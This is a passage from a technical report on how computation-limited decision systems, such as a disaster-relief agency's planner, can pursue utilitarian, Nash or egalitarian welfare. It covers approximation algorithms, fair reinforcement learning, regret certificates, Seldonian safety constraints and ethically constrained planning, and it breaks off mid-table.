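Kanwal and colleagues tabulate only three of the 32 possible combinations of sanctions, but calculating the others with their equations produces nothing better in either the short or the long run. The reversal depends on the parameters they chose. If the discount factor is 0.75 instead of 0.9, sanctioning the connector beats sparing the connector even over an unlimited horizon, and a decision maker who looks only two steps ahead chooses correctly between the two. The example proves that a short horizon can reverse a choice, but doesn't show how often it does so on real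 platforms.

### How merging people removes the best action

Merging people into groups can cause the same loss, however far ahead the system looks. If the system groups the extremists with the connector, it must sanction all three or none of them, so it cannot sanction only the extremists. Its best remaining option is to sanction all three, and regret is again about 0.32.

A different grouping loses nothing. If the two extremists form one group, the two moderates another, and the connector stays separate, the best action remains available. Applying the cost model to the example, with α = β = 1, p = 2 and a budget of 300, shows the advantage of grouping people well:

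| Representation | Breadth | Greatest depth | Sanctions chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate people | 11 | 5 | Extremists and connector |
| Three groups | 5 | 7 | Extremists only |
| Two groups | 3 | 9 | Extremists and connector |

The breadths exclude links inside a group. The most detailed picture leads to the wrong choice because the system lacks the computing power to look far enough ahead. The two-group picture allows the longest forecast but doesn't allow the right action. Only the three-group picture leads to the best choice, and it needs no extra computing power.

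However, the model has a gap in how it treats merged groups. Kanwal and colleagues count the computation needed for the simplified graph but let events unfold according to the true dynamics. With three groups this is harmless, because the people in each group start alike and have the same neighbours, so simulating the groups gives the correct result. With two groups, the connector is grouped with the extremists but differs from them. Simulating their average would introduce forecasting errors, which the model excludes, and simulating them separately would take as much computation as the full graph. In a real population hardly any two people are exactly alike, so nearly every grouping would raise this problem.

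The system also needs a way to find the right grouping. The three-way grouping is easy to recognise in a network of five people once someone has worked out the best action. Calculating regret requires the value of the best plan, which a system on a limited budget normally cannot compute. Designers can measure regret in small test cases and hope that the groupings that work there also work for larger populations.

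### Ethical theories as ways to spend a budget

Kanwal and colleagues use the model to reinterpret five ethical theories as strategies for limited agents, an approach related to resource-rational contractualism. Each strategy combines a typical breadth and depth with a way of evaluating or restricting plans:

| Theory | Breadth | Depth | Treatment of plans | Suitable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
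| Act utilitarianism | High | Moderate | Adds up welfare | Many people who affect one another little |
| Rule-based ethics | Moderate | Moderate | Excludes any plan that breaks a rule | Strict rules and limited scope |
| Contractualism | Low | High | Compares totals for the worst-off person | A few people with serious objections |
| Virtue ethics | Very low | None | Follows trained dispositions | Decisions in real time |
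| Care ethics | Local | Moderate | Counts effects on relationships | Close-knit groups |

A utilitarian agency would use most of its computing budget on considering as many people as possible. A contractualist agency would consider few people but trace the consequences for each of them far enough to find their strongest objection. An agency guided by care ethics would model the relationships around one person in detail and ignore more distant ones.

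Rules save effort by reducing the number of plans to compare. With 20 optional projects, for example, a rule that forbids ten of them leaves 1,024 combinations instead of about a million. But each additional person or future step can bring more restrictions, and eventually no plan may satisfy them all. An agent following virtue ethics doesn't forecast when deciding, because it has already learned how to respond. This is fast, but the learned response may suit the situation poorly.

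The simplified formula for computation cannot properly represent either of these savings. It omits the effort of search, which rules reduce, so it assigns an agent that follows rules as much computation as one that considers every plan at the same breadth and depth. The effort of acquiring good dispositions doesn't count towards the budget because it comes before the decision. Kanwal and colleagues don't attempt to compare the five strategies, which would require counting both kinds of effort. They call their mappings schematic and describe the regions that the theories occupy as caricatures.

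The strategies also differ in how they rank outcomes, not only in how they spend the budget. Given the earlier choice between welfare levels of (9, 9, 1) and (5, 5, 5), a utilitarian picks the first and a contractualist who compares the worst-off picks the second, and more computing power wouldn't make them agree. Kanwal and colleagues allow for this by giving contractualism a different way of evaluating plans, but they measure everyone's regret by the same additive M*, so the contractualist's choice counts as a mistake even with unlimited time to think. The model can therefore explain disagreements between people who share an objective but simplify the world differently. Its mathematics doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether it can also explain the disagreement between ethical theories.

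## Approximation algorithms and what their ratios promise

When a system can't find the best plan before its deadline, it can use a faster method with a proven limit on how much welfare is lost. Some polynomial-time methods guarantee more than 60% of the best achievable welfare for any number of people. The known guarantees for the worst-off person are much weaker and can shrink as the population grows.

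### Projects with diminishing returns

Suppose the agency can open k shelters and wants to serve as many people as possible. Some people could be served by more than one shelter, so opening one shelter may reduce the number of people another would add, but never increases it. Computer scientists call a total with this property submodular. The greedy method first opens the shelter that serves the most people, then repeatedly opens the one that adds the most people not yet served, until k are open.

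Opening k shelters greedily, each time choosing the one that adds most to the total, always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%. Adding the optimal set of k shelters to those already open would bring the total to at least the optimum, so one of them alone must close at least 1/k of the remaining gap. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the optimum, which is less than 1/e.

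With two shelters to open, the greedy method is guaranteed to serve at least 75% as many people as the best pair would. Suppose a shelter in the west could serve 4,000 people, one in the east could serve another 4,000, and one in the middle could serve 2,050 from each group. The greedy method opens the middle shelter first because it serves the most people, 4,100. Either of the other shelters then adds only 1,950. The total is 6,050, or 76% of the 8,000 people that the west and east shelters would have served together.

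The same ratio is achievable for utilitarian welfare when the agency divides indivisible items and each is worth less to people who already have more, as Li (2021) notes in *A constant-factor approximation algorithm for Nash Social Welfare with submodular valuations*. One method works in small steps, each raising the probability that an item goes to whoever would currently gain most from it, and then uses the final probabilities to draw a recipient for each item. If the system can only query the values of particular bundles, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e unless P = NP. The guarantee no longer applies if projects are worth more together, like a shelter and its access road.

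### Dividing items under Nash welfare

For Nash welfare with additive values, the best ratio stood at e^(1/e), or about 1.445, for eight years. Viswanathan (2026) improves it slightly in *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations*, starting from a method that works as follows:

1. The system gives each person a probability of receiving each possible bundle. For every item, the probabilities of all the bundles that contain it must add up to 1 across the population. Under these conditions, the system maximises the average expected logarithm of welfare. Every real allocation is a special case, so the result is at least as high as the best allocation's.
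2. From these probabilities, it calculates each person's share of each item, such as 0.6 of a boat.
3. It lines up each person's shares from the most to the least valuable item and cuts the line into portions of size 1. A random draw gives the person one whole item from each full portion, and coordinates the draws so that no two people receive the same item.

The first step is a linear program with exponentially many variables, but a polynomial-time method can solve it almost exactly. The loss comes from the third step. Suppose the program gives someone a generator with probability 1 − q and otherwise a large bundle of small items. Their share of each small item is q. With probability q, they miss the generator and get roughly a fraction q of the intended bundle, which lowers the expected logarithm of their welfare by q ln(1/q). That loss is greatest at q = 1/e, where it equals 1/e, and Viswanathan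 cites a proof that no other pattern causes a larger loss. The geometric mean is therefore at least e^(−1/e), or about 69%, of the optimum on average over the random draws.

Viswanathan's improvement works because people who receive a generator hardly need their small items. The system hands out the large items first, then moves small items from the people who got a large one to those who didn't. Much of the proof deals with items that are large for one person and small for another. The new ratio is e^(1/e) − c for some unspecified c above zero, so the gain may be tiny.

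Viswanathan also reports that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a ratio better than 1.069 unless P = NP. This rules out any guarantee above about 93.5% of the optimum, a much stronger limit than Lee's 1.00008. The best possible guarantee for additive values therefore lies between 69% and 93.5%.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, collect the current ratios for other cases. In this table, n is the number of people, and the last column assumes that P and NP differ:

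| Objective | How a person's items combine | Best ratio | Guaranteed share of the optimum | Highest share not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Diminishing returns | 1.58 | 63% | 63% |
| Nash | Additive | Just under 1.445 | Just over 69% | 93.5% |
| Nash | Diminishing returns | About 3.56 | 28% | 63% |
| Minimum | Additive | Proportional to √n | Falls as 1/√n | 50% |

Progress on approximating Nash welfare with diminishing returns has been fast. Li's ratio in 2021 was 380, a guarantee of less than 0.3% of the optimum, but it was the first that didn't get worse as the number of people grew.

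*A constant factor approximation for Nash social welfare with subadditive valuations* (2023) extends constant ratios to any values for which two bundles are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. This excludes items that are worth more together, such as a boat and its engine. To achieve a constant ratio, the system must be able to ask people which bundle they would buy at given prices. Chen and colleagues note that if it can only ask what a bundle is worth, even a ratio slightly better than n can require exponentially many questions.

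In a population of a million, √n is 1,000, so the worst-off person is guaranteed about a thousandth of the best achievable minimum, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Another approach guarantees a ratio of about m^ε for m items, where designers can choose any fixed ε above zero. With a million items and ε = 0.1, m^ε is only about 4, but the running time grows as m to a power proportional to 1/ε. If that power were 10, the method would need 10^60 steps. If everyone values the items identically and additively, polynomial-time methods can get as close to the best minimum as desired.

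### Learning to act fairly over time

When the agency makes a sequence of decisions, fair choices depend on what each person has already received. Welfare Q-Learning, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. Each entry is a vector of estimated future rewards, with one number per person. At every step, the program does four things:

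1. It usually picks the action with the highest value of W(r_acc + γ^c Q(s, a)), where W is the welfare function, r_acc is the vector of rewards so far in this run, and c is the number of steps taken. Occasionally it picks an action at random to explore.
2. It observes the reward r and the next state s′, and finds the action a* with the highest value of W(γQ(s′, a*)).
3. It moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a*).
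4. It adds γ^c r to r_acc.

Fan and colleagues argue that the table converges to a unique set of values for any welfare function. Their proof assumes that an update always brings two different tables closer together, but this can fail when a tiny difference between them changes which action looks best. Suppose a driver repeatedly chooses which of two villages to serve, each visit is worth 1, the state never changes, and γ is 0.9. If the table favours the first village, its value for that action must be (10, 0), with a Nash product of 0. Serving the second village once and then the first forever would yield (9, 1), with a product of 9, so the table should favour the second village. But if it favours the second, by the same argument it should favour the first.

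No stable table exists in this case. Repeated exact updates eventually alternate between values of about (5.26, 4.74) and (4.74, 5.26) for the best action. Learning in ever smaller steps may average out the oscillation, but the published proof doesn't establish this. If a process always ends, never returns to an earlier state and has no tied actions, the values settle, starting from the end and moving backwards.

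A stable table doesn't guarantee the best policy either. Its entries estimate what would happen if, from the next step on, the program ignored past rewards, but in step 1 the program takes them into account. Fan and colleagues therefore treat the entries as rough lower estimates of what is achievable, and claim no approximation ratio.

The tests of Welfare Q-Learning used two simulated worlds, with 10,000 decisions per episode and results averaged over 50 runs. In one, a taxi served several routes, and in the other, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords. Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest Nash welfare in both. In the taxi world, the best weighted sum had the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights led the taxi to serve every route. Switching between policies that each served one route came close to Welfare Q-Learning, but only after a search found that 227 steps was the best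 interval between switches. Welfare Q-Learning took longer to converge as the number of routes grew.

Fan and colleagues also changed the recorded value of swords to 50. The weighted-sum agent had neglected swords, but now collected them and ignored gems, while the Nash agent kept roughly the same balance. (To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, they added a small constant to everyone's reward, so the Nash agent's immunity to such changes was only approximate.)

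*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) presents a later method that does have a provable guarantee. It illustrates the problem with a taxi that has three time steps left. The taxi can complete three rides in neighbourhood A (3, 0), two in B (0, 2), or one in each (1, 1). No weighted sum ranks (1, 1) first, but Nash welfare does.

The algorithm adds the remaining time and each person's running total to the state, and rounds the totals to a grid to keep the table finite. When the number of people is constant and the welfare function is smooth, the result is provably close to the best expected welfare, and the running time grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions.

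Both conditions are restrictive. Even with rounding, the number of combinations of totals grows exponentially with the number of people, so the method suits a few large groups better than a population of individuals. Smoothness requires small changes in rewards to cause only small changes in welfare, but Nash welfare is very steep near zero. If four people have 100 each and the fifth has nothing, the geometric mean is 0, but giving the fifth person 0.01 raises it to about 16. To keep such jumps below 1, the system would have to track totals to within a hundred-millionth.

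Policies of this kind also need reward information after deployment (*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, 2026), so a relief agency would have to keep measuring how each village was faring. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues use neural networks to pursue the same objective in problems with too many states to list in a table.

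When the agency averages each person's welfare over outcomes before combining people, it can also obtain guarantees without knowing the probabilities in advance. Mandal and Gan give an algorithm that always plans for the most favourable model that fits the data so far. For egalitarian welfare, its total regret over T runs grows as √T, so the average regret per run halves when the number of runs quadruples. For Nash welfare, they prove that regret can grow exponentially with the number of people. Much of that growth arises because they measure regret by the product of everyone's welfare, which can itself reach H^n for n people and runs of H steps.

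### Portfolios for officials who disagree about fairness

All these methods need a welfare function. If officials can't agree on one, the system can offer them a short list of policies that includes a good choice for each view. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) call a set of policies an α-approximate portfolio if, for every p from minus infinity to 1, some policy in the set achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible p-mean.

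One or two policies can be enough for this, as with the three options from the beginning of this report, A (9, 9, 1), B (8, 5, 4) and C (5, 5, 5). B alone achieves at least 80% of the best p-mean for every p. The better of A and C achieves at least 91% for every p, even though B is the best by Nash welfare.

To build a portfolio for n people, the algorithm of Kim and colleagues starts at p_0 = −ln n / ln(1/α). At or below this value, any policy's p-mean is at most 1/α times the welfare of its worst-off person, so the best policy at p_0 is good enough for every lower p as well. The algorithm then moves upwards:

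1. It finds the best policy for the current p and adds it to the portfolio.
2. By repeatedly halving an interval, it searches for a higher value of p up to which this policy still achieves a share α of the optimum. Because a p-mean never falls as p rises, comparing the policy's score at the lower end of an interval with the best score at the upper end covers everything in between.
3. It moves to that value and repeats both steps until it reaches 1.

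For the three options and α = 0.9, the algorithm adds C at p = −10.4, B at p = −0.43 and A at p = 0.82. It keeps all three although A and C would have been enough, so it does not always find the smallest possible portfolio.

The size of the portfolio is O(ln κ / ln(1/α)), where κ is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest. The algorithm adds each policy after the first at a value of p where the best achievable score is at least 1/√α times the best score at the previous value, and over the whole range that score can't rise by more than a factor of κ. With κ = 100 and α = 0.9, fewer than 90 policies are always enough, whatever the population. The number of optimisation problems the algorithm must solve grows only with ln ln n, which is 2.6 for a million people and 3.1 for eight billion. The lowest reward must be above zero, and the bound grows without limit as that reward approaches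 zero.

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations of disaster relief for 12 groups of neighbourhoods and of taxi routes, and on data from an Indian health programme that chooses which mothers receive calls from health workers. They also tried a shortcut that solves only one problem for each policy it adds. It begins with p_0 and 1, then repeatedly tries the midpoint of the interval where the current portfolio seems weakest. The shares in the table are the lowest that they found at any p:

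| Setting | Policies | Share of the optimum | Problems solved | Share with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | 1 | 71% | 2 | 89% |
| Disaster relief | 2 | 90% | 9 | 92% |
| Disaster relief | 4 | 99.8% | 43 | 92% |
| Health calls | 2 | 98% | 7 | 94% |
| Health calls | 7 | 100% | 69 | 99% |
| Taxi | 3 | 97% | 44 | 92% |
| Taxi | 8 | 87% | 118 | 90% |
| Taxi | 10 | 99% | 144 | 92% |

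The portfolios were much smaller than the theoretical bound, but one fell short of its guarantee. Kim and colleagues set α to 0.9 for the taxi portfolio of eight policies, but it achieved only 87%. The theorem assumes that the system solves each problem exactly, and for the taxi problem they used Welfare Q-Learning, which may not. In all three settings, they also chose from a finite set of already trained policies, so 100% means as good as the best policy in that set, and a better one may exist outside it.

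Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a single neural network to provide a set of fair policies. They use the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives the largest weight to the worst-off. Of the three options, C ranks first with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, B with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A with weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The network takes the weights as an input, so officials can change them without retraining it.

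Siddique and colleagues prove that policies that are fair in this sense belong to the convex coverage set, which contains every policy that is best for some fixed weighting of the people. This is consistent with the taxi example, where no weighting favours (1, 1), because they apply the welfare function to average outcomes. A taxi that serves only A on 40% of days and only B on the rest averages (1.2, 1.2), which beats (1, 1), although each day one neighbourhood gets nothing. Their theorem narrows the search for fair policies, but doesn't bound how close the trained network comes to the best one.

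### Sampling the population

If the agency wants to maximise average welfare, it doesn't have to predict every plan's effect on every person. Suppose it has k options and scales each person's welfare to lie between 0 and 1. It draws n people at random and calculates their average welfare under each option. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded numbers, limits the probability that the sample average for one option is wrong by ε or more to

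2e^(−2nε²)

The probability that this happens for at least one of the k options is at most k times as large. Requiring 2k e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

For ten options, an error of 0.05 and a 1% risk of failure, this is ln(2,000)/0.005, so 1,521 people are enough. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, and the number of options hardly matters:

| Options | People needed |
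|---|---|
| 10 | 1,521 |
| 100 | 1,981 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,823 |
| Every combination of 60 projects | 9,378 |

Fewer than 10,000 people are therefore enough to estimate average welfare under every combination of 60 projects. Finding the best combination can still be intractable, because sampling people doesn't reduce the number of combinations. The formula assumes that the sample is random and that the system predicts each sampled person's welfare correctly. A larger sample won't correct bias in those predictions.

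Choosing the option with the highest sample average can lose up to 2ε, since the system may overestimate the chosen option by ε and underestimate the best one by the same amount. If ε is 0.05, the loss can reach 0.1. This bound is absolute, so the ratio it guarantees depends on the best option's average welfare. If that average is 0.8, the agency gets at least 87.5% of it, but if it is 0.08, the bound doesn't rule out choosing an option with an average of zero. Halving ε requires sampling four times as many people.

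Sampling also works for Nash welfare if nobody's welfare is close to zero. If everyone's welfare is at least 0.01, the logarithms of welfare span a range of ln 100, or about 4.6, and the required sample grows by the square of that range. A sample of about 32,000 people is then enough to estimate the geometric mean for ten options to within about 5%. No such bound holds if even one person may have zero welfare, because that person alone would make the Nash welfare zero.

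Egalitarian welfare has the same problem. Suppose a plan severely harms one person in a million. A sample of 1,521 people has about a 0.15% chance of including anyone who is harmed. A 95% chance of including at least one such person requires a sample of about three million from a very large population, or 950,000 from a population of exactly a million.

Random samples can still reveal more common harms. For each of ten plans, the same 1,521 people are enough to estimate the share of the population below a given welfare level to within five percentage points. To protect rarer groups, the agency has to look for them deliberately, for example by checking which households depend on powered medical equipment before it approves a plan that cuts off electricity.

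### Where a ratio misleads

A high ratio for total welfare doesn't limit any individual's loss. Suppose the best plan gives each of a million people a welfare of 10, and an approximation method achieves 99% of the total. The missing 100,000 units could be spread evenly, leaving everyone with 9.9, or 10,000 people could have nothing while everyone else still has 10.

Nash welfare differs between these two outcomes, but an approximation ratio for it gives individuals little more protection. A method that guarantees 69% of the best geometric mean may leave half the population unaffected and give the other half 48% of what they would have had. In a population of a million, one person's welfare could fall to almost nothing without noticeably changing the geometric mean, provided it stayed above zero.

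Even an exact solution can treat someone badly. Mandal and Gan prove that the policy with the best Nash welfare gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy that is best for the worst-off, again counting average outcomes. They also prove that this bound can't be improved, so for a million people the guarantee is only a millionth of that amount.

Some methods apply egalitarian welfare to groups, which hides losses within a group. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* (Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern, 2025) studies how to choose central points and assign each person to one, as an agency might do with shelters. Its egalitarian objective minimises the burden on the worst-off demographic group. A group's burden combines its members' average distance with a penalty for clusters where the group is over- or under-represented. If 999 members of a group live 1 km from their shelter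 and one lives 101 km away, the average is only 1.1 km. An approximation ratio for this objective limits the average but doesn't protect the member who lives 101 km away.

Ratios also depend on where zero is set, even for utilitarian welfare, which ranks plans the same way wherever zero is. A plan that produces 50 units when the best produces 100 achieves 50%. If the designers move the zero point so that every plan scores 900 units more, the same plan achieves 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, though nobody is better off.

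A method can also be optimal on one welfare measure and fall short on a closely related one. *AETDICE* (2026) gives an example with three actions whose results are consistent with rewards of (1, 9), (4, 4) and (9, 1) for two objectives, which could represent two people. Tossing a coin between the two unequal actions gives average rewards of (5, 5), which maximizes the Nash welfare of average rewards. But whichever action the coin picks, the geometric mean of the rewards is 3, while the equal action gives 4. The coin toss therefore achieves 100% of the optimum on the first measure and 75% on the second.

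A low ratio can mislead too, because it describes the worst possible input. A method guaranteed to reach only 28% of the optimum may usually come close to it, and a bound calculated for a particular answer can sometimes show that the answer is close.

To limit individual losses, the agency could require every plan to give each person a minimum level of welfare. If the minimum applies to each person's average welfare across outcomes, each requirement adds one linear constraint to Mandal and Gan's program, but people can still fall below the minimum in an actual outcome. With indivisible items, deciding whether any allocation gives everyone the minimum is as hard as maximising the welfare of the worst-off person, the objective with the weakest guarantee in the table of ratios.

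## Certificates and safe defaults when time runs out

A system that has to stop at a deadline can sometimes prove that its plan is closer to optimal than its method's approximation ratio guarantees.

Suppose the deadline arrives while the flood agency's system is still evaluating three plans. It doesn't know the exact welfare that any of them would produce, but it has proved a lower and an upper bound for each:

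| Plan | Lower bound | Upper bound | Greatest possible regret if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbags | 60 | 72 | 30 |
| Pumps | 55 | 59 | 35 |
| Evacuation | 65 | 90 | 7 |

The system can discard the pumps because they produce at most 59, while sandbags produce at least 60. It should choose evacuation. Only sandbags could turn out better, and they produce at most 72 while evacuation produces at least 65, so the regret is at most 7.

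"Evacuation is within 7 units of the best of these three plans" is a certificate. It is sound, meaning that it is true whenever the bounds are correct, even if evacuation isn't the best plan. For example, the true values might be 70 for sandbags and 66 for evacuation. "Evacuation is the best plan" may also be true, but the system hasn't proved it and shouldn't assert it.

To find the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, the system subtracts each plan's lower bound from the highest upper bound among the other plans and picks the plan with the smallest difference. Picking the plan with the highest lower bound can give a different answer. If the bounds for sandbags were 66 and 72, sandbags would have the highest lower bound, but choosing them could lose up to 24 units, while choosing evacuation could lose at most 7.

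### For every input, with high probability, or for one case

The greedy method for choosing two shelters always serves at least 75% as many people as the best pair, and the system can state this before seeing a map. With a map, it can also calculate a certificate for that map. Suppose the two largest shelters could each serve 4,000 people, and 200 people live near both. Opening both serves 7,800 people. No pair can serve more than 4,000 + 4,000 = 8,000, so this choice serves at least 97.5% as many people as the best pair.

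Bounds based on a random sample hold only with high probability. A 95% guarantee means that at most 5% of the samples the agency could have drawn would produce a false bound, and the system can't detect whether it drew one of them. If each of the three intervals in the table holds with probability 95%, all three hold together with probability at least 85%, so the regret bound of 7 is guaranteed only with probability 85%. An agency that relied on such a bound every day could average as many as 55 false bounds a year.

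### From people's intervals to a welfare interval

A system may have an interval for each person or group and need one for overall welfare. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, shows that this takes only one assumption, that welfare never falls when somebody gains. Applying the welfare function to all the lower bounds gives a lower bound on welfare, and applying it to all the upper bounds gives an upper bound. For two of the options from the beginning of this report, with each person's welfare known to within 1 unit, the intervals are:

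| Estimated welfare | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 1 | 5.33 to 7.33 | 0 to 5.85 | 0 to 2 |
| 8, 5, 4 | 4.67 to 6.67 | 4.38 to 6.46 | 3 to 5 |

The intervals for the average and the minimum are 2 units wide, the same width as each person's interval. The Nash interval for the unequal option is almost 6 units wide, because the third person's welfare might be zero.

Cousins proposes measuring harm instead of welfare. His "malfare" is a p-mean of each group's average loss with p at least 1, so higher values of p give more weight to the group that suffers most. With m random observations from each of g groups and losses between 0 and r, the estimated malfare is wrong by at most

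r √(ln(2g/δ) / (2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten groups, 1,000 observations of each, losses between 0 and 1, and a 5% risk of failure, this is about 0.055. The same sample supports the bound for every p from 1 to infinity, so officials can collect the data before they agree on how much extra weight to give the worst-off group.

Welfare functions can need far more data. *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) proves that the number of observations needed grows only polynomially unless p is close to 0 (the Nash case) or some group is very small, in which case the paper's bound grows exponentially. If 99% of people have a welfare of 1 and the other 1% have a welfare of 0, raising the small group's welfare to 10^−100, a change no survey could detect, raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.1. Nash welfare is therefore the hardest of the three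 main functions to certify.

Cousins also adapts his bounds to progressive sampling, in which a system starts with a small sample and enlarges it until the bounds are narrow enough. Easy cases therefore need less data. The system must divide the permitted risk among its checks, because each check is another chance to stop on a misleading sample. With ten planned checks and a total risk of 5%, each check is allowed 0.5%, which makes a typical interval about 27% wider.

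### Tightening bounds before the deadline

An anytime algorithm can be stopped at any point and return the best plan it has found, whose value is a lower bound on the optimum. Branch-and-bound, a standard search method, also maintains an upper bound. It divides the possible plans into groups, calculates an upper bound on the value of the plans in each group, and discards any group whose bound is no higher than the value of the best plan found.

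Suppose the agency has 10 million dollars for these projects, whose benefits simply add up:

| Project | Cost in millions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 6 | 54 |
| Clinic | 5 | 40 |
| Shelter | 6 | 42 |
| Radio network | 4 | 20 |

The system picks projects in order of welfare per dollar, skipping any that don't fit the remaining budget. This selects the bridge and the radio network, with a total welfare of 74. To find an upper bound, the system allows partial funding. The bridge and four-fifths of the clinic would yield 54 + 32 = 86, and no plan made of whole projects can do better, so the regret is at most 12.

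The system then separates plans with the bridge from plans without it. With the bridge, only the radio network fits, so these plans yield at most 74. Without it, the clinic and five-sixths of the shelter would yield 75, so the regret is now at most 1. Finally, the system divides the plans without the bridge into those with the shelter, which yield at most 62, and those without, which yield at most 60. Both limits are below 74, so the original plan is optimal.

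The system had the best plan from the start, but if it had stopped then, it could have guaranteed only that the loss was at most 12. On larger problems, a gap can remain when time runs out, because branch-and-bound may take exponential time on NP-hard problems.

To reduce regret caused by prediction errors, the agency would need better predictions, because searching longer doesn't correct those errors.

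### Acting, computing, deferring or keeping a default

A regret bound also limits the value of further computation. In the example with sandbags, pumps and evacuation, further analysis can gain at most 7 units, so if the delay needed to finish it would lose at least that much, the agency should act at once. The expected gain may be far smaller. If the true values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in their intervals, knowing them exactly would gain only about 0.2 units on average.

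The system should use any further computation to try to raise evacuation's lower bound or reduce the upper bound for sandbags. Lowering evacuation's upper bound from 90 to 80 wouldn't reduce the regret from choosing it.

Deferring to an official makes sense if she knows something that the system doesn't, such as which of several permissible weights to use. Suppose her answer would raise welfare by 5 units on average, she has an 80% chance of replying in time, and waiting loses 2 units. Deferring then gains an average of 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 units. If the bounds are wide only because the search is unfinished, she may have no better basis for choosing than the system does. Either way, the system needs a plan ready in case she doesn't reply.

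That plan is the default. A cautious system departs from it only for a plan whose lower bound is higher than the default's welfare, so it never does worse than the default if the bounds hold. If the default is worth 62, evacuation passes and sandbags don't. If it is worth 68, neither passes and the system keeps the default, although this may give up as much as 22 units of welfare, while choosing evacuation would risk a regret of at most 7. The same bounds can therefore lead to different choices, depending on whether the system minimises its greatest possible regret or refuses to risk doing worse than the default.

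### Learning under high-probability constraints

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build this kind of caution into machine learning. They call their methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a permitted risk δ. The designer must then ensure that

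Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where a(D) is the solution that algorithm a produces from data D. A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a promising candidate and the other to test whether the candidate meets the constraint with enough confidence. If not, it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the agency requires average welfare in the poorest district to be at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a test sample of 1,000 households, the candidate plan averages 0.53. With a 5% risk of error, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.491, so the plan fails. If a sample of 2,000 also averaged 0.53, the bound would be 0.503 and the plan would pass.

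Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with approximately 95% probability. The 95% is approximate because these versions use statistical assumptions that are not exactly true. In a related test with five definitions of fairness, two existing fairness methods each violated at least one definition, while the Seldonian methods reliably enforced all five without a significant loss of accuracy.

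Their other experiment simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. The algorithm kept the patient's existing dosing policy until it was confident that a new one wouldn't make low blood sugar more common. It made no unsafe change in 200 trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. A standard algorithm that was only penalized for low blood sugar often proposed policies that increased it. The first algorithm could improve treatment with one to five months of data, but the patient stays on the old policy during those months, even if a better one exists. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle, not a treatment ready for use.

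Cousins objects that nobody can say in advance how much data a constraint will require. If average welfare in the poorest district is really 0.501, the sample must include about 1.5 million households for even a 50% chance of passing the test. His own method has no such constraint. It looks for a model whose malfare is close to the lowest achievable, and the data it needs depends on the permitted error, the number of groups and the kind of model. However, the lowest achievable malfare may still be unacceptably high, in which case a Seldonian algorithm can refuse to return a model.

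*Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which develops a different kind of guarantee, points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one trained by another algorithm. An agency that buys a trained system could run the safety test on it, but a failure wouldn't show how to repair it. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues investigate how to steer a trained policy towards welfare-based fairness without retraining it.

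### Planning within permitted policies

When a system makes a sequence of decisions, certifying each action separately may not work. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) finds that whether an action is a mistake depends on the rest of the policy. For example, sending today's supplies to the north village may be fair only if tomorrow's go to the south village.

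Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, therefore apply ethical restrictions to whole policies. Their planner maximises performance on a task among the policies that meet a moral constraint. They give three examples, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

- **Divine command theory.** The policy must have no chance of entering any forbidden state.
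- **Prima facie duties.** The expected total penalty for neglecting duties must stay within a tolerance.
- **Virtue ethics.** The policy may use only actions that a moral exemplar has taken in the same state.

All three constraints are linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so the planner can find the best permitted policy by linear programming. By Svegliato and colleagues' formulas, for a problem with 100 states and ten actions, evaluating a constraint with five forbidden states takes at most 10,000 basic operations. Evaluating a constraint with two duties would take about 600,000.

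The restrictions can still cost a lot in performance. Svegliato and colleagues call the loss the "price of morality" and measured it for a simulated car whose only other aim was to reach its destination quickly. The table gives the loss on three journeys, as a percentage of the value of the best unrestricted policy:

| Restriction | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
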